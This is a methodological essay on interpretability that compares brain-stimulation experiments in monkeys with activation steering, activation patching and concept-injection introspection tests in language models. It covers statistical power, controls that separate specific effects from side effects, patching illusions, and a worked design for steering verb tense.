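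McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that contribute to recovery. They compared the model's activations on correct pairs of requests and answers with those on shuffled pairs, and selected 26 features that differed. Setting these to zero during steering lowered the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Zeroing random features that were equally active gave a rate of 4.2 percent, not significantly different from the original. On 20 new requests, the recovery rate was 5.0 percent, and zeroing the 26 features reduced it by 30 to 45 percent. About half of these features were more active on matching answers than on shuffled ones, and zeroing either half helped reduce recovery, so the set isn't just a detector of off-topic text.

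Visible recovery is too rare to explain most failures of steering, since more than 96 percent of the large model's responses showed none. But the recovery rate rose to 14.8 percent when the prompt also told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. An experimenter who scores only the end of each answer would count these recoveries as cases where steering had no effect. Scoring the beginning and end separately would avoid this mistake.

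### How many trials does a null result need?

A result that isn't statistically significant may still be compatible with a large effect. In one of Fetsch and colleagues' sessions, the light shifted choices in the expected direction by the equivalent of 4.6 percent correlated dots over the first 500 trials (p = 0.14). The implied 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 percent in the opposite direction to about 11 percent in the expected direction, a range that includes both zero and an effect twice as large as the estimate.

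The number of trials that a null result needs can be worked out in advance. Take an MT experiment with n trials, half of them with current, and a monkey that is correct about 80 percent of the time. In a logistic model, a trial with probability P of one choice carries information P(1 − P), here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The current's effect c is a difference between two halves of n/2 trials each, so its standard error is approximately

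√(1/(0.16 × n/2) + 1/(0.16 × n/2)) = 5/√n

If each percent of correlated dots adds b = 0.1 to the log-odds, the standard error of the equivalent evidence c/b is 50/√n percent. With 400 trials, about the length of a typical session in Katz and colleagues' experiment, the standard error is 2.5 percent, so the 95 percent interval extends 4.9 percent on either side of the estimate.

Even at a site with no effect, the estimate will rarely be exactly zero. An 80 percent chance that the interval excludes a shift of d percent requires a standard error of at most d/2.8, which takes n = (140/d)² trials.

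| Shift to exclude (correlated dots) | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 7.7% | about 330 |
| 4% | about 1,200 |
| 2.1% | about 4,400 |
| 1% | about 19,600 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many trials. One session can rule out the 7.7 percent shift that Newsome and colleagues measured at one MT site, but not the shifts of 2.1 and 1.0 percent that Hanks and colleagues found in LIP. Pooling sessions helps only if the effect lasts, because adding hundreds of trials in which the monkey has already compensated makes the measured average effect smaller as well as more precise.

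If an event never occurs in n independent responses from a model, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Excluding a recovery rate of 3.8 percent therefore requires 79 responses without a recovery, and excluding 0.5 percent requires 600.

Detecting a small difference between two low rates takes many responses. An experimenter needs about 5,000 in each condition, close to the number McKenzie and colleagues used, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. With 500 in each, the chance would be about 14 percent, and the ablation would probably have appeared to do nothing. These figures assume independent responses, but many responses to the same 38 requests are not fully independent, so the number needed is higher.

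Reading probabilities directly from the model reduces the number of trials needed. In the test with restaurant reviews, suppose that steering's effect on the log-odds of "yes" varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1. Running 100 prompts with and without the vector gives a standard error of 0.1, enough for an 80 percent chance of excluding an average effect of 0.28. Counting "yes" and "no" answers instead would take about 2,500 answers for the same precision, by the formula used for the monkey. If each favorable review adds 0.5 to the log-odds, an effect of 0.28 equals about half a review. The experimenter could then report that this vector, at this layer and these tokens, changes the log-odds on average by less than about half as much as one favorable review does.

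## Could the subject be responding to the intervention itself?

Even when an intervention changes behavior, the site may not represent what the experimenter thinks it does. A monkey might change its answer because the current feels strange. A language model might write something different because the steering vector makes its internal state unusual, regardless of which concept the vector represents.

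In the MT experiments, Newsome and colleagues found that the current pushed choices toward the neurons' preferred direction at 29 of the 30 effective sites, whichever light stood for that direction. A reaction to the current itself would have left a different pattern. A distracting sensation would have made the monkey judge the dots less accurately, which lowers the sensitivity b. A habit such as looking at the upper light whenever something felt odd would have shifted choices toward the same light at every site. In the face experiment by Afraz, Kiani and Esteky, current at sites that did not prefer faces could have felt just as odd, but it almost never shifted the monkeys' answers. The monkeys may still have noticed the current, but noticing it can't explain the direction of their choices.

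### Monkeys learn to report a current

In 2007, Murphey and Maunsell trained monkeys to report microstimulation itself, without making a visual judgment. Cicmil and Krug report that, after thousands of trials, the weakest current the monkeys could reliably detect across five visual areas ranged from about 6 microamperes in V1, the primary visual cortex, to 11 in IT, the inferotemporal cortex. The motion experiments used 10 microamperes, which is within this range, so a monkey trained to detect current might well have noticed it.

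The monkeys in the motion experiments had no such training. Without it, monkeys reliably detect strong currents in V1 but not microstimulation in later visual areas. However, Cicmil and Krug point out that an untrained animal might perceive the current from the start and not report it, because the sensation seems unrelated to the task. If that were the whole explanation, performance during training should jump once the animal realizes that reporting the sensation earns a reward. Instead, it improves slowly, as it does when animals practice a difficult visual judgment.

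Learning to detect a current can also change what the stimulated site does. In Ni and Maunsell's 2010 experiment, the detection threshold in V1 fell from about 50 to 5 microamperes over a few thousand trials, according to *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks*. Visual sensitivity declined during this learning, but retraining restored it, so lasting damage from the current is an unlikely cause. Nobody measured the neurons' tuning before and after, so the change could lie in V1 or in how later stages use its signals. Experimenters who want to know how a site contributes to vision should test that before training the animal to detect current there.

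Repeated stimulation can also make detection harder. Cone, Ni and colleagues (2018), in *Electrical Microstimulation of Visual Cerebral Cortex Elevates Psychophysical Detection Thresholds*, studied monkeys that already knew the task. At heavily stimulated V1 sites, thresholds rose by an average of 3.8 percent per 1,000 trials and recovered only partly overnight. Thresholds changed little at four sites that received just 100 trials a day. A site's detection threshold therefore depends on how much it has already been stimulated.

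### What the monkey sees affects what it notices

Stimulation that barely affects performance on one task can be easy to detect. Afraz (2023), in *Behavioral optogenetics in nonhuman primates; a psychological perspective*, compares two experiments on IT. Both used optogenetics, the method Fetsch and colleagues used in MT, which controls neurons through a light-sensitive protein. In one, silencing face-selective neurons lowered monkeys' accuracy at judging the sex of a face by only about 2 percent. In the other, monkeys had to report whether they had been stimulated, and at comparable light levels they were correct more than 90 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

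The comparison is loose because the first experiment silenced neurons and the second excited them, but it still shows the risk of judging an intervention by a single task. Afraz uses the term "projective field" for all the behaviors that change when a neuron's activity changes. A task chosen to match the neuron's tuning measures only one part of that field and can miss a large effect elsewhere.

The detection task shows that part of the effect is visual. A monkey looks at a picture for one second, and on a random half of trials a 200-millisecond flash excites about a cubic millimeter of IT. The monkey then looks at one of two targets to report whether there was a flash. The picture gives no clue to the answer, yet *Image-dependence of the detectability of optogenetic stimulation in macaque inferotemporal cortex* (Azadi, Bohn and colleagues, 2023) reports that detection depended strongly on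 which picture the monkey was viewing and was hardest when the screen was blank.

In *Behavioral detectability of optogenetic stimulation of inferior temporal cortex*, Lafer-Sousa, Wang and colleagues (2023) then varied only the size of the pictured object. As it shrank from 8 degrees of visual angle to 1, two monkeys became worse at detecting the same flash. With no object at all, only one of them performed significantly above chance. These results fit better with the flash distorting whatever the monkey is already looking at than with it adding a spot of light, which should have been easiest to notice on an empty screen. The monkeys couldn't detect light from an array over the same region in the other hemisphere, where the neurons had no light-sensitive protein, so they weren't responding to a visible glow or to heat.

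Two studies from the same laboratory differ on where the picture has its influence. Dinh, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *Visual stimuli amplifies the effect of optogenetic stimulation in the inferotemporal cortex*, reported that IT neurons were less active during stimulation when the screen was blank. Karami, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?*, found that the light raised firing by similar amounts with and without a picture. In their analysis of the neural activity, the rate of correctly identified flashes was still lower with a blank screen (74 percent) than with a picture (92 percent).

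Karami and colleagues suggest that a later stage registers the flash only when activity in IT crosses a threshold. For example, if the neurons fire 40 times per second with a picture and 20 times without one, and the flash adds 30, the totals are 70 and 50. With a threshold of 60, the later stage would register only the flash delivered with the picture. The 2026 recordings come from one monkey that was viewing passively, so they don't show that this threshold determines what an animal reports.

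Afraz and colleagues also looked for pictures that resemble the effect of the light. A computer program altered an image step by step, keeping changes that made the monkey more likely to report a flash when there was none. After about 40,000 trials for each site and starting image, the monkey falsely reported a flash on 60 to 100 percent of unstimulated trials with the altered pictures, which makes them a kind of equivalent evidence for the light. *Behavioral detectability of optogenetic stimulation of inferotemporal cortex* (Shahbazi, Azadi and Afraz, 2024) found that flashes were easier to detect with starting images whose final versions were more distorted (r = 0.71).

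In IT, then, the monkey seems to notice the intervention by seeing different content, so noticing and seeing aren't rival explanations. Finding out how specific that content is requires comparing the pictures with other distortions of equal strength. If those distortions fooled the monkeys as often, the pictures would show only that the animals treat any odd-looking image as a sign of stimulation.

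### Asking a model about an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) used a form of activation steering called concept injection to test whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect an injected concept. Lindsey told the model that a researcher may have injected a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. While the model processed the question and answered, Lindsey added the vector for a concept, such as bread, to its activations at one layer.

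The strongest model detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. Without an injection, the production models almost never claimed to detect one. As in the experiments on monkeys, trials without the intervention are essential, because a model that always answered "yes" would appear to detect every injection.

Some Claude variants did claim to detect thoughts that were not there. Anthropic had trained these "helpful-only" variants to refuse less, with less emphasis on honesty and harmlessness. Lindsey also tested models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These models gave many false alarms, and none scored above zero when Lindsey subtracted the false-alarm rate from the rate of correct identifications. Lindsey concludes that the later training is key to identifying thoughts correctly.

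That score is strict, because a correct identification requires the model to name the concept and a false alarm does not. Suppose a model reports 60 percent of injections, names the concept in 20 percent, and gives false alarms in 30 percent of trials without an injection. It scores −10, although it says "yes" twice as often when there is something to detect. A score of zero or below therefore doesn't prove that a model can't tell the two kinds of trial apart.

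Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure these abilities separately in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They record how often the model reports an injection, how often it reports one falsely, and how often it both reports the injection and names the concept. For a fourth measure, they begin the model's answer with "yes", so that it only has to name the concept. A model that does poorly on the third measure but well on the fourth has information about the concept but doesn't report it without that help. Across a range of prompts, they found a moderate detection rate and no false alarms.

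*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available Llama and Qwen models and found that they could detect an injection but not reliably identify the concept. We would expect this if the models respond to something unusual rather than to the content.

Its detection rates leave out answers that were garbled, off topic or hallucinated, which became more common as the injection got stronger. Such answers are little evidence about detection, but dropping them can make a rate look high. If 60 of 100 answers are garbled and the model reports an injection in 20 of the other 40, the rate is 50 percent of usable answers but 20 percent of all trials, and a reader needs both figures to compare injection strengths.

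### Detection or a push toward "yes"?

An added vector might raise the probability of the word "yes" without giving the model any information about its own state. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested this possibility in models that process both text and images. In the main experiment, the experimenters showed the model a plain gray image while injecting a concept, and asked it to report separately what it saw, what it was thinking and whether there had been an injection. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection and named the concept as a thought, not as something in the image.

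Gemma-3-27B succeeded in 34.7 percent of trials with an injection at layer 37 of 62 and a strength of 0.2. It reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. The experimenters also injected concepts before unrelated factual questions whose correct answer was "no". The models said "yes" to at most 8 percent of these, compared with 5 to 10 percent without an injection or with a random vector, so the injections didn't make the models more likely to say "yes" in general.

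Naming the concept needs its own control, because a steering vector for bread makes any mention of bread more likely. The experimenters therefore injected the same concepts with a second prompt that didn't ask about thoughts. Among the models that followed this prompt, only Gemma-3-27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model, reported 61 percent of concept injections, 9 percent of random ones and none when there was no injection. But it named the concept in only 3.3 percent of trials, compared with 8.7 percent under the second prompt. Its reports show that it can distinguish an injection from no injection, and mostly a concept from a random vector, but not that it can identify the concept.

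*Latent Introspection* (2026) stops the injection before asking the model about it, which makes a direct push toward "yes" less likely. The injection can then affect the answer only through the stored activations of earlier tokens. Its effect was negligible when the prompt gave no further information. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access these stored activations, the model reported 39.9 percent of injections, with false reports in 0.8 percent of trials. With a poetic document instead, the model said "yes" 47 percent of the time without an injection and less often with one, which should not happen if the vector simply favored "yes."

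These results also show that when a model reports nothing, that is weak evidence that it has nothing to report. The first and second conditions used the same injections and differed only in the explanation. Untrained monkeys may similarly perceive a current that they have no reason to report.

A LessWrong post on *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* objects to the word "introspection". Lindsey's definition requires a model's report to be accurate, grounded in the internal state it describes and internal in origin. It also requires the model to represent that state to itself, which Lindsey concedes the experiments don't demonstrate directly. The post argues that this "meta" step is central to introspection in people. This objection to the name doesn't affect how to interpret steering experiments, where it matters only that an intervention can change a model's answers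 about interventions, whatever process produces them.

### Measuring sensitivity without counting "yes"

A low detection rate can mean that the subject is insensitive or that it says "yes" only when it is very sure. Psychologists separate these with the sensitivity measure d′, which experimenters can calculate from two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a correct report of an intervention. The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 16 percent becomes −1. These four imaginary subjects have the same sensitivity:

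| How readily the subject says "yes" | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very readily | 97.7% | 50% | 47.7 points | 2 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 68 points | 2 |
| Reluctantly | 50% | 2.3% | 47.7 points | 2 |
| Very reluctantly | 16% | 0.1% | 16 points | 2 |

Cone and colleagues avoided the problem with a forced choice. Each trial had two intervals marked by tones, the current came in one of them, and the monkey reported which. A reluctance to say "yes" has no effect on this task, and a slight preference for one interval has little effect. Under the usual assumptions, all four subjects in the table would choose correctly 92 percent of the time. With this method, the experimenters found thresholds below 50 microamperes at all of more than 250 V1 sites.

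The rates in *Latent Introspection* correspond to a d′ of about 2.2, if we treat the averages as a single subject's rates. A model with that d′ would be right about 94 percent of the time in a forced choice, a much stronger result than detecting 40 percent of injections. To test this, an experimenter could give a model two passages, add the vector to the tokens of one and ask which passage it was. The vector should be in the first passage in half of the trials and in the second in the other half, since models may favor one option.

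### Do detection and steering peak at the same layer?

Gemma-3-27B reported injections made 60 percent of the way through the model, close to the middle layers that researchers often choose for steering broad traits. The results come from different models and vectors, so they don't show whether the same layer is best for both reporting and steering. There is reason to expect a difference in late layers, because a model needs enough remaining layers to turn an injection into an answer about its state. Raising the probability of a particular word doesn't require that computation and can work even at the last layer.

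An experimenter could measure both with the restaurant reviews by adding the same vector to the same review tokens and changing only the question that follows. One question would be whether the restaurant is good, which measures the vector's effect in favorable reviews. The other would be whether the researcher altered the model's activations. The experimenter should also ask the reverse, whether the activations were left alone, in case the vector simply makes "yes" more likely. The probabilities should be read at the first word of the answer, before the model can infer the injection from its own strange text. The experiments on recovery from steering showed that off-topic text alone can make a model start over.

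The results might look like these invented numbers:

| Layer | Effect on the restaurant question (favorable reviews) | Sensitivity to the injection (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 14 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

At layer 14, the vector changes the judgment even though the model can barely detect the injection, so a reaction to the injection is an unlikely cause. At layer 20, either explanation is possible. To test between them, the experimenter could inject an unrelated concept, such as volcanoes, and adjust its strength until the model detects it as well as the original vector. If the model's answer about the restaurant depends on detecting an injection, the volcano vector should change that answer too. A random vector of the same length may not be a fair substitute, since Qwen3-VL-8B reported concept injections almost seven times as often as random ones.

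The detection question should include an explanation of how injections work, since a model may otherwise fail to report information it has. The restaurant question should omit it, because telling a model that someone may have altered its activations could change how it judges the reviews. A model can answer the two questions in separate runs from the same starting point, so measuring detection doesn't affect the steering result, whereas weeks of detection training in a monkey could change the site under study.

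## Which controls separate a specific effect from a side effect?

An intervention has a specific effect if it changes behavior through the signal the experimenter meant to change. A side effect can produce the same change in behavior another way, for example by biasing the response directly or by disturbing a later stage. Researchers who stimulate monkeys' brains use several standard comparisons to tell the two apart, and most of these have a counterpart in language models.

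| Control in monkeys | What it can rule out | Counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without current, mixed in at random | A habit of the animal, or drift during the session | The same prompts without the vector |
| Current at untuned sites | Any current having the same effect | An unrelated vector of the same length |
| The same response with nothing to decide | A direct push on the response | A prompt that asks the model to copy the answer word |
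| A stimulus outside the neurons' receptive field | A general preference for one answer | Prompts to which the steered property is irrelevant |
| The same rewards with and without current | An incentive to follow the current | The same instructions with and without the vector |

The monkey experiments above include examples of each. Stimulating IT sites that did not prefer faces almost never biased choices. In LIP, stimulation barely changed how quickly monkeys looked at a single light. In MT, its effect shrank or disappeared when the dots lay outside the neurons' receptive field.

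Runs with and without steering have to match in everything else, including the text-generation settings. For example, McKenzie and colleagues penalized repetition because strongly steered models tend to repeat themselves. This penalty can change a model's text even without steering, so the unsteered runs need it too.

### A larger reward weakens the current's effect

Equal rewards keep a monkey from gaining anything by following the current, but the size of the reward also matters. In *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions*, two monkeys judged which way a transparent cylinder of dots was rotating while current was applied to MT on a random half of trials. The drink for a correct answer grew as a monkey got more answers right in a row, up to a maximum of twice the average of the smaller rewards.

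Microstimulation shifted choices toward the neurons' preferred rotation at 28 of 48 sites. At these sites, the median shift was 0.88 times the monkey's discrimination threshold when the reward was small and 0.67 times when it was large.

The accumulation model suggests why. If the current adds m to the evidence in each millisecond, the average new evidence is kx + m, where k is the monkey's sensitivity to the stimulus x. Adding m/k to x would have the same effect as the current, so the equivalent evidence is m/k. A higher bound makes the monkey more accurate but leaves m/k unchanged, because the evidence from the current and the stimulus is added together before the total is compared with the bound. Higher sensitivity reduces m/k. If m is 0.1 and k rises from 0.01 to 0.0125, the equivalent evidence falls from 10 to 8.

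In the fitted model, k was 38 percent higher with large rewards in one monkey and 80 percent higher in the other, while the bound was 21 and 38 percent lower. The experimenters concluded that reward affects both how the brain represents the stimulus and how it reaches a decision. But the monkeys always watched for two seconds, so the experimenters had no decision times to check these estimates against.

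The monkeys might instead have noticed the current and corrected for it when the reward was larger. To test this, the experimenters replaced the current with a real change in the cylinder's depth signal and marked those trials by turning the dots from black to white. One monkey earned a reward only for the answer that would have been correct without the change. After 45,000 training trials, the added signal still shifted its choices, and the shift did not differ significantly between large and small rewards. The model predicts this too, because higher sensitivity amplifies the added signal as much as the original one.

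An experimenter who compares two sites should keep the rewards the same, or a difference in motivation could look like a difference between the sites. Language models receive no reward while they run, but instructions can have a similar influence. When instructed to get back on track, the largest model McKenzie and colleagues tested started over in 31.7 percent of steered responses, compared with 7.4 percent without the instruction. Its first attempts scored about the same either way, so the instruction left the initial effect of steering intact but made it less likely to last until the end of the answer.

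### Silencing a site can disrupt its neighbors

Silencing a brain site can impair a behavior even if the site plays no direct part in it. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how the neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky and colleagues came across this problem in rats trained to press a lever in a certain pattern. The rats could no longer do it after an injection of muscimol temporarily silenced their motor cortex. During one injection, Ölveczky accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex, and then decided to destroy that part permanently for comparison. Ten days later, the rat pressed the lever correctly without having practiced since the damage. More rats showed the same difference between temporary and permanent loss.

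*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* reports that silencing a brain area called Nif severely degraded the courtship songs of zebra finches. Silencing Nif also disturbed HVC, an area that receives signals from Nif and is essential for song. After permanent damage to Nif, however, both HVC and the songs returned to normal within days. HVC apparently depends on steady input from Nif, but not on any information about the song in that input.

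Recovery after permanent damage can also happen because another brain area takes over. *Methods matter* describes two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either one causes only a temporary impairment, but destroying both causes a lasting one, so each can take over from the other. Relearning is an unlikely explanation for the rats' recovery because they had no practice, and the recordings from HVC make a takeover less likely in the finches. In other experiments, only measurements outside the silenced site can distinguish these explanations.

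Those measurements should include nearby tissue. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, experimenters used light to silence neurons in the upper layers of a monkey's primary visual cortex. The neurons at the target went quiet, but responses to visual stimuli became unstable in the surrounding tissue, where the light suppressed some and strengthened others.

Setting a model component's output to zero carries a similar risk. Suppose an attention head contributes 5.5 when a sentence is about the past and 4.5 when it is about the present, and later layers work properly only when the contribution is near 5. Setting the output to zero removes the information about time, but it also removes the contribution that later layers need. Replacing the output with its average of 5 removes the same information and changes the contribution by only 0.5.

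### How a patch can use a route the model doesn't

Patching has its own side effects. Instead of replacing a whole activation, researchers often replace only the part of it that lies along one direction, hoping to isolate a single piece of information. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

h_patched = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can mislead. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and later layers use only the second. The first is 1 if Mary's name comes first in the sentence and −1 if John's does. The second is always 0. If Mary comes first in prompt A and John comes first in prompt B, their activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The activation has no influence on the answer, because the second number never changes, so replacing B's whole activation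 with A's has no effect.

We now patch only along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71). The values of v · h for A and B are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), to B's activation, which becomes (0, 1). The prompts differ only in the first number, which later layers ignore. The patch changes the answer because later layers respond to the 1 in the second position, which no prompt produces.

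Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to the other person, so the correct next word is "Mary". The researchers trained a direction at layer 8 so that patching along it would make the model treat the two names as if they had swapped places. They measured how much of the gap between the scores for the correct and incorrect names the patch removed. When it removes more than 100 percent of the gap, the model usually prefers the wrong name.

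| What the patch replaces | Share of the gap removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP activation has 3,072 entries, but the MLP adds a vector of only 768 entries to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. Removing the part of the MLP direction in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect, and further tests supported the conclusion that the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues suggest that unused routes also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing did not find them.

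### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see such directions as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that removing the ignored part of a direction can make even a genuine one look illusory.

Their example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had already used. It turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the signal. If the input is 1 and the experimenter patches in the third number from a run with an input of 5, the output is 5. But part of the direction (0, 0, 1) has no effect on the output, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder gives an output of only 1.8.

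That result depends on the remainder's length, which is 0.45, although the patching formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales such vectors. Rescaling removes the apparent illusion, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the illusion larger. The rescaled direction is (0, 0.894, 0.447), and patching along it gives an output of exactly 5. But rescaling also restores the full effect of (0.71, 0.71, 0), which Makelov and colleagues consider illusory in this network. Because there is only one output number, both directions leave the same remainder, so the test cannot distinguish them.

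Patching the whole component is a more reliable check because it doesn't require splitting the direction. In GPT-2, patching the whole MLP did not push the answer toward the wrong name at all. The same result could occur if the MLP contained two signals about name order that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs.

Wu and colleagues also regard changing 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve the gap between two scores with hardly any effect, such as lowering the correct answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. GPT-2's gap was much larger, with odds of about 33 to 1 on average in favor of the correct name. Removing 46.7 percent of that gap would reduce the odds to about 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial effect but too small to change most answers.

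Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is stronger. To change a model's answer about one fact into its answer about another, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may produce one particular answer without representing anything general. Wu and colleagues recommend training a direction on many examples and testing it on others.

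### The choice of prompt and score

The results of patching a whole component can also depend on how the experimenter alters the prompt and measures the change. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared adding random noise to the key words, as in causal tracing, with replacing them with similar words, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

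On 145 pairs of factual prompts, the effect of patching MLPs in GPT-2-XL after adding noise peaked clearly around layer 16. Swapping words instead of adding noise gave a peak only a half to a fifth as high. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, though, swapping produced the sharper peak.

The sentences about Mary and John suggest a reason for the difference. Certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, and on normal prompts they gave it 58 percent of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda swapped a name, these heads attended to the new correct name in the same way. When they added noise instead, the heads gave 26 percent of their attention to one name and 21 percent to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that guide them then recovered about half of the model's normal preference for the correct name, compared with all of it after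 a swap. The noise removed information from the prompt but also disrupted the mechanism under study.

The choice of score matters most for components that work against the correct answer. If swapping a name lowers the correct name's probability to 0.03, patching in a harmful component can lower it by at most another 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a component as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of at least 0.027. One attention head that earlier work had identified as harmful lowered the probability by 0.022, so they missed it. They detected it when they used the logit difference as the score instead, which has no lower limit.

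Causal tracing also restored several neighboring layers at once. With windows of five layers, the peak effect was 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. Such a peak reflects the layers' joint effect, so it is weak evidence about the middle layer alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible, using the logit difference, and patching single layers first.

### Activations that no input would produce

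Noise is one of many ways to create an activation that a model would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* tested three common methods and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding a difference of means, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and patching a trained subspace. This can be harmless, for example if the change doesn't affect later layers.

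The same study gives a small worked example of a harmful case. A network gives answer A if any of three units is active. Natural inputs of type A activate the first or second unit but never the third, and inputs of type B activate none. Adding the usual difference-of-means vector to one of the B inputs changes the answer to A, but only by activating the third unit. An experimenter who checked only the answer would count this as a success, although no natural input produces A this way.

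An edit that seems harmless in one context can also change the answer in another. In an extended version of the network, another part of the model adds a number to the computation. The edited input still gives answer A if that number is below 0.75, but gives a third answer, C, if it is between 0.75 and 1. Without the edit, the network would not give C in that range. The study therefore recommends reporting how far an edit moves activations from their natural range and testing the edit in different contexts.

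One possible safeguard is to move the edited activation to the nearest point between natural activations of type A. In the worked example, this removes the effect. But that point is the average of the two natural A activations, and the network doesn't answer A there. The loss of the effect is therefore hard to interpret, because averaging natural activations can produce an activation that the network doesn't handle normally.

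Another safeguard is to penalize unnatural activations while training the subspace to patch. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In simulated data, subspaces that produced more natural activations also worked better on classes left out of training. The penalty reduces the risk that a patch works through a hidden route but can't eliminate it.

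### Comparing a steering vector with other vectors

Adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector tests whether any change of that size to the activations would alter the behavior. One random vector is not enough, because its effect might be unusually large or small. If the steering vector were no different from 19 random ones, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all 19, so 19 is the smallest number that allows a test at the 5 percent level.

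Comparing a steering vector only with random vectors can make its effect look more specific than it is, because random vectors rarely point in directions that later layers respond to. In the Qwen model that Shih and colleagues steered, a random vector had much less effect than the intended one, but a vector from another task had a larger effect than both. If they had tested only the random vector as a control, they would have wrongly concluded that the effect depended on the intended vector's content. Good controls therefore include vectors built in the same way for other behaviors.

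To find out whether another vector could do as well as the one being tested, an experimenter also has to search for its best layer and coefficient. Shih and colleagues chose these settings on data kept apart from the test, but the settings still suit the vector they were chosen for.

Tests of unrelated abilities can show whether an intervention does broader damage. Silencing a face patch, for example, impaired the detection of faces but did not significantly impair the detection of bodies or shoes. These tests must be sensitive enough to detect damage. If a model answers nearly every question correctly with great confidence, steering can do considerable damage before the model's accuracy falls, but log-odds can reveal the damage earlier.

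Even if a vector affects one task but not another, the first task may simply be easier to disrupt. Testing two vectors on two tasks can rule this out. If a tense vector changes tense but not whether a noun is plural, and a plural vector does the reverse, a difference in how easily the tasks are disrupted can't explain both results.

### A worked design for steering verb tense

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a steering vector changes the tense in which a model continues a story. The study could proceed as follows:

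1. Write passages of four sentences about a person's routine, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "After lunch, she". Let x be the number of sentences in the past tense minus the number in the present tense.
2. Measure the log-odds of the past form of a suitable verb against its present form, such as "walked" against "walks".
3. Divide the passages and verbs into three sets. Use one to build the vector, one to choose the layer and coefficient, and one only for the final test.
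4. Build the vector from the activations at the last token, subtracting the mean for passages in the present tense from the mean for the same passages in the past tense.
5. Before the final test, write down the smallest effect that would matter and use enough passages to exclude it.
6. Run the test passages with and without the vector, and fit a + bx + cS to the log-odds, with S = 1 for steered runs.

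If b is 0.5 and c is 2, the vector has the same effect as raising x by 4, which is equivalent to changing two of the four sentences from present to past. The experimenter would then run these controls:

| Control | Result if the vector changes tense | What that result would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | Log-odds rise steadily with x | The model ignores tense in these passages |
| The vector subtracted | A shift toward the present | Any disturbance favors the past |
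| 19 random vectors of the same length | Little effect | Any push of this size works |
| Vectors for plurals, negation and politeness | Little effect | Any meaningful vector works |
| Irregular verbs, such as "sang" and "sings" | The same shift | The vector favors words ending in "-ed" |
| "Repeat this word: walks" | Little effect | The vector favors past forms even with no tense to choose |
| Singular or plural nouns, and factual questions | Little effect | The vector disrupts the model broadly |
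| The whole activation from the past-tense version | A shift toward the past | The site normally has no influence on tense |
| The vector at natural scale | A smaller but measurable shift | The effect requires an unnaturally large activation |

The main test and the first four controls involve 25 conditions. Running each condition on 200 test passages takes 5,000 short runs, which is practical for a model. A monkey that completed 1,000 trials in a session would have only 40 per condition. By the formula used earlier for MT, the 95 percent interval for each comparison would extend about 11 percent correlated dots on either side of the estimate, too wide to detect the 7.7 percent shift that Newsome and colleagues measured at one site.

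The controls are most useful when their results differ. If the vector adds 2 to the log-odds in the stories and 1.8 in the copying task, most of its effect is probably a push toward past-tense words. If the vector works at full length but not at natural scale, and patching in the natural activation doesn't work either, then the vector can control tense from that site, but there is no evidence that the model normally controls tense there.

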